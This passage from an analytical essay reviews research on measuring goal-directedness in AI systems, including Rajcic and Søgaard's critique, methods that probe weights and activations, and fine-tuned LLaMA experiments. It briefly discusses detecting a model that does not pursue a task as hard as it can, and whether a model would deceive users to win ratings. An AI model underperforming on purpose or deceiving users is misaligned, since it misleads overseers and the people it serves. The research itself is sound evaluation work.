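*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a related measure from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well we can predict its actions if we assume it is trying to maximize some quantity. A mouse that always takes the best route to a piece of cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if a black hole replaced the cheese and pulled the mouse in no matter which way it went, every route would be equally good, so wandering would look the same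 as deliberate pursuit.

Like the mouse, a mother in a large population at Fisher's equilibrium cannot affect the quantity being measured, because changing her ratio of sons to daughters does not change her expected number of grandchildren. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero for any quantity that a system cannot affect, so it would give her zero even if grandchildren were all she wanted. When males are scarce, a mother who bears only sons would score high even if she had inherited a fixed ratio, so the measure would also have to cover her behavior when males are common.

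Another method, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, separates a model's willingness to do a task from its ability to do it. They first test a language model's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully. If the model does much worse than that, it may not be pursuing the task as hard as it can. The method avoids mistaking inability for unwillingness, but it only measures how far a model pursues a goal the researchers have already chosen.

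Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and it may or may not care whether it can eat now. They also point out that the best action often depends on what others do. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and allowing for this soon makes the calculations unmanageable. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each describes how well a chosen model fits a system.

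This conclusion is too strong if it suggests that one goal attribution is as good as another. The permeable wall gave a clear reason to prefer "move right" to "go to the wall", and similar experiments could separate many of the mouse's possible goals. A developer also does not need to settle every detail. It may not matter whether a model wants high ratings from these users or from any users, but it does matter whether the model would deceive them to get a rating. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, though they admit it is uncertain how well a simulation matches real use.

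### Looking for goals inside a network

If a model's behaviour is consistent with several goals, a researcher can try to look inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work, because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. To demonstrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They then trained another program, a *classifier*, to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance, and a more flexible classifier also failed.

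The result is not very surprising, because networks that behave identically can have different weights. In a network with a hidden layer of ten units, for example, reordering the units doesn't change what the network does, so there are 3,628,800 lists of weights for the same behaviour. A classifier with at most 1,000 examples may never learn to ignore such differences. But the weights still determine all of a network's answers. A researcher could give each network points from both tasks and see which it sorted correctly, unless most of the networks did well on both. The experiment therefore shows that these classifiers could not read the task from the raw weights, not that the weights held no information about it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the choice of classifier may partly explain the result.

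Sorting points is also not much like having a goal. A network's answers did not affect which point it saw next, so by Butlin's standard none of these networks had a goal for the classifier to find.

The search could be harder in large language models, which have billions of weights and many more ways to produce the same behaviour. But it could also be easier, because researchers often compare models that began as copies of one another, so the same unit is more likely to have a similar function in each. They can also look at *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular text, instead of the weights.

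The work that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize did both. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward, if only a reward for doing exactly that. They therefore compared two processes that could have produced a policy. One picks a random reward and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the other picks a policy at random. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is to have come from the first process than from the second. If a classifier gives the first process a probability of 80%, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Policies with high scores tended to reach more states and spend less time standing still.

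They then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token of an answer, and others on a single random token, to represent a world where rewards are rare. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that received feedback on ten tokens between the two groups.

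So a classifier can find traces of training in a large model, which is a reason not to extend the result from the small networks too far. But the classifier detected how much feedback a model had received, not its goals. Two models with opposite goals could have been rewarded equally rarely, and they would then get similar scores.

A model may also have no stored goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who recorded the activity of brain cells in mice learning multi-step tasks. The cells tracked how far a mouse had progressed towards its next goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If some language models work similarly, a search for a representation of the end result could find nothing even in a model that reliably pursues that result.
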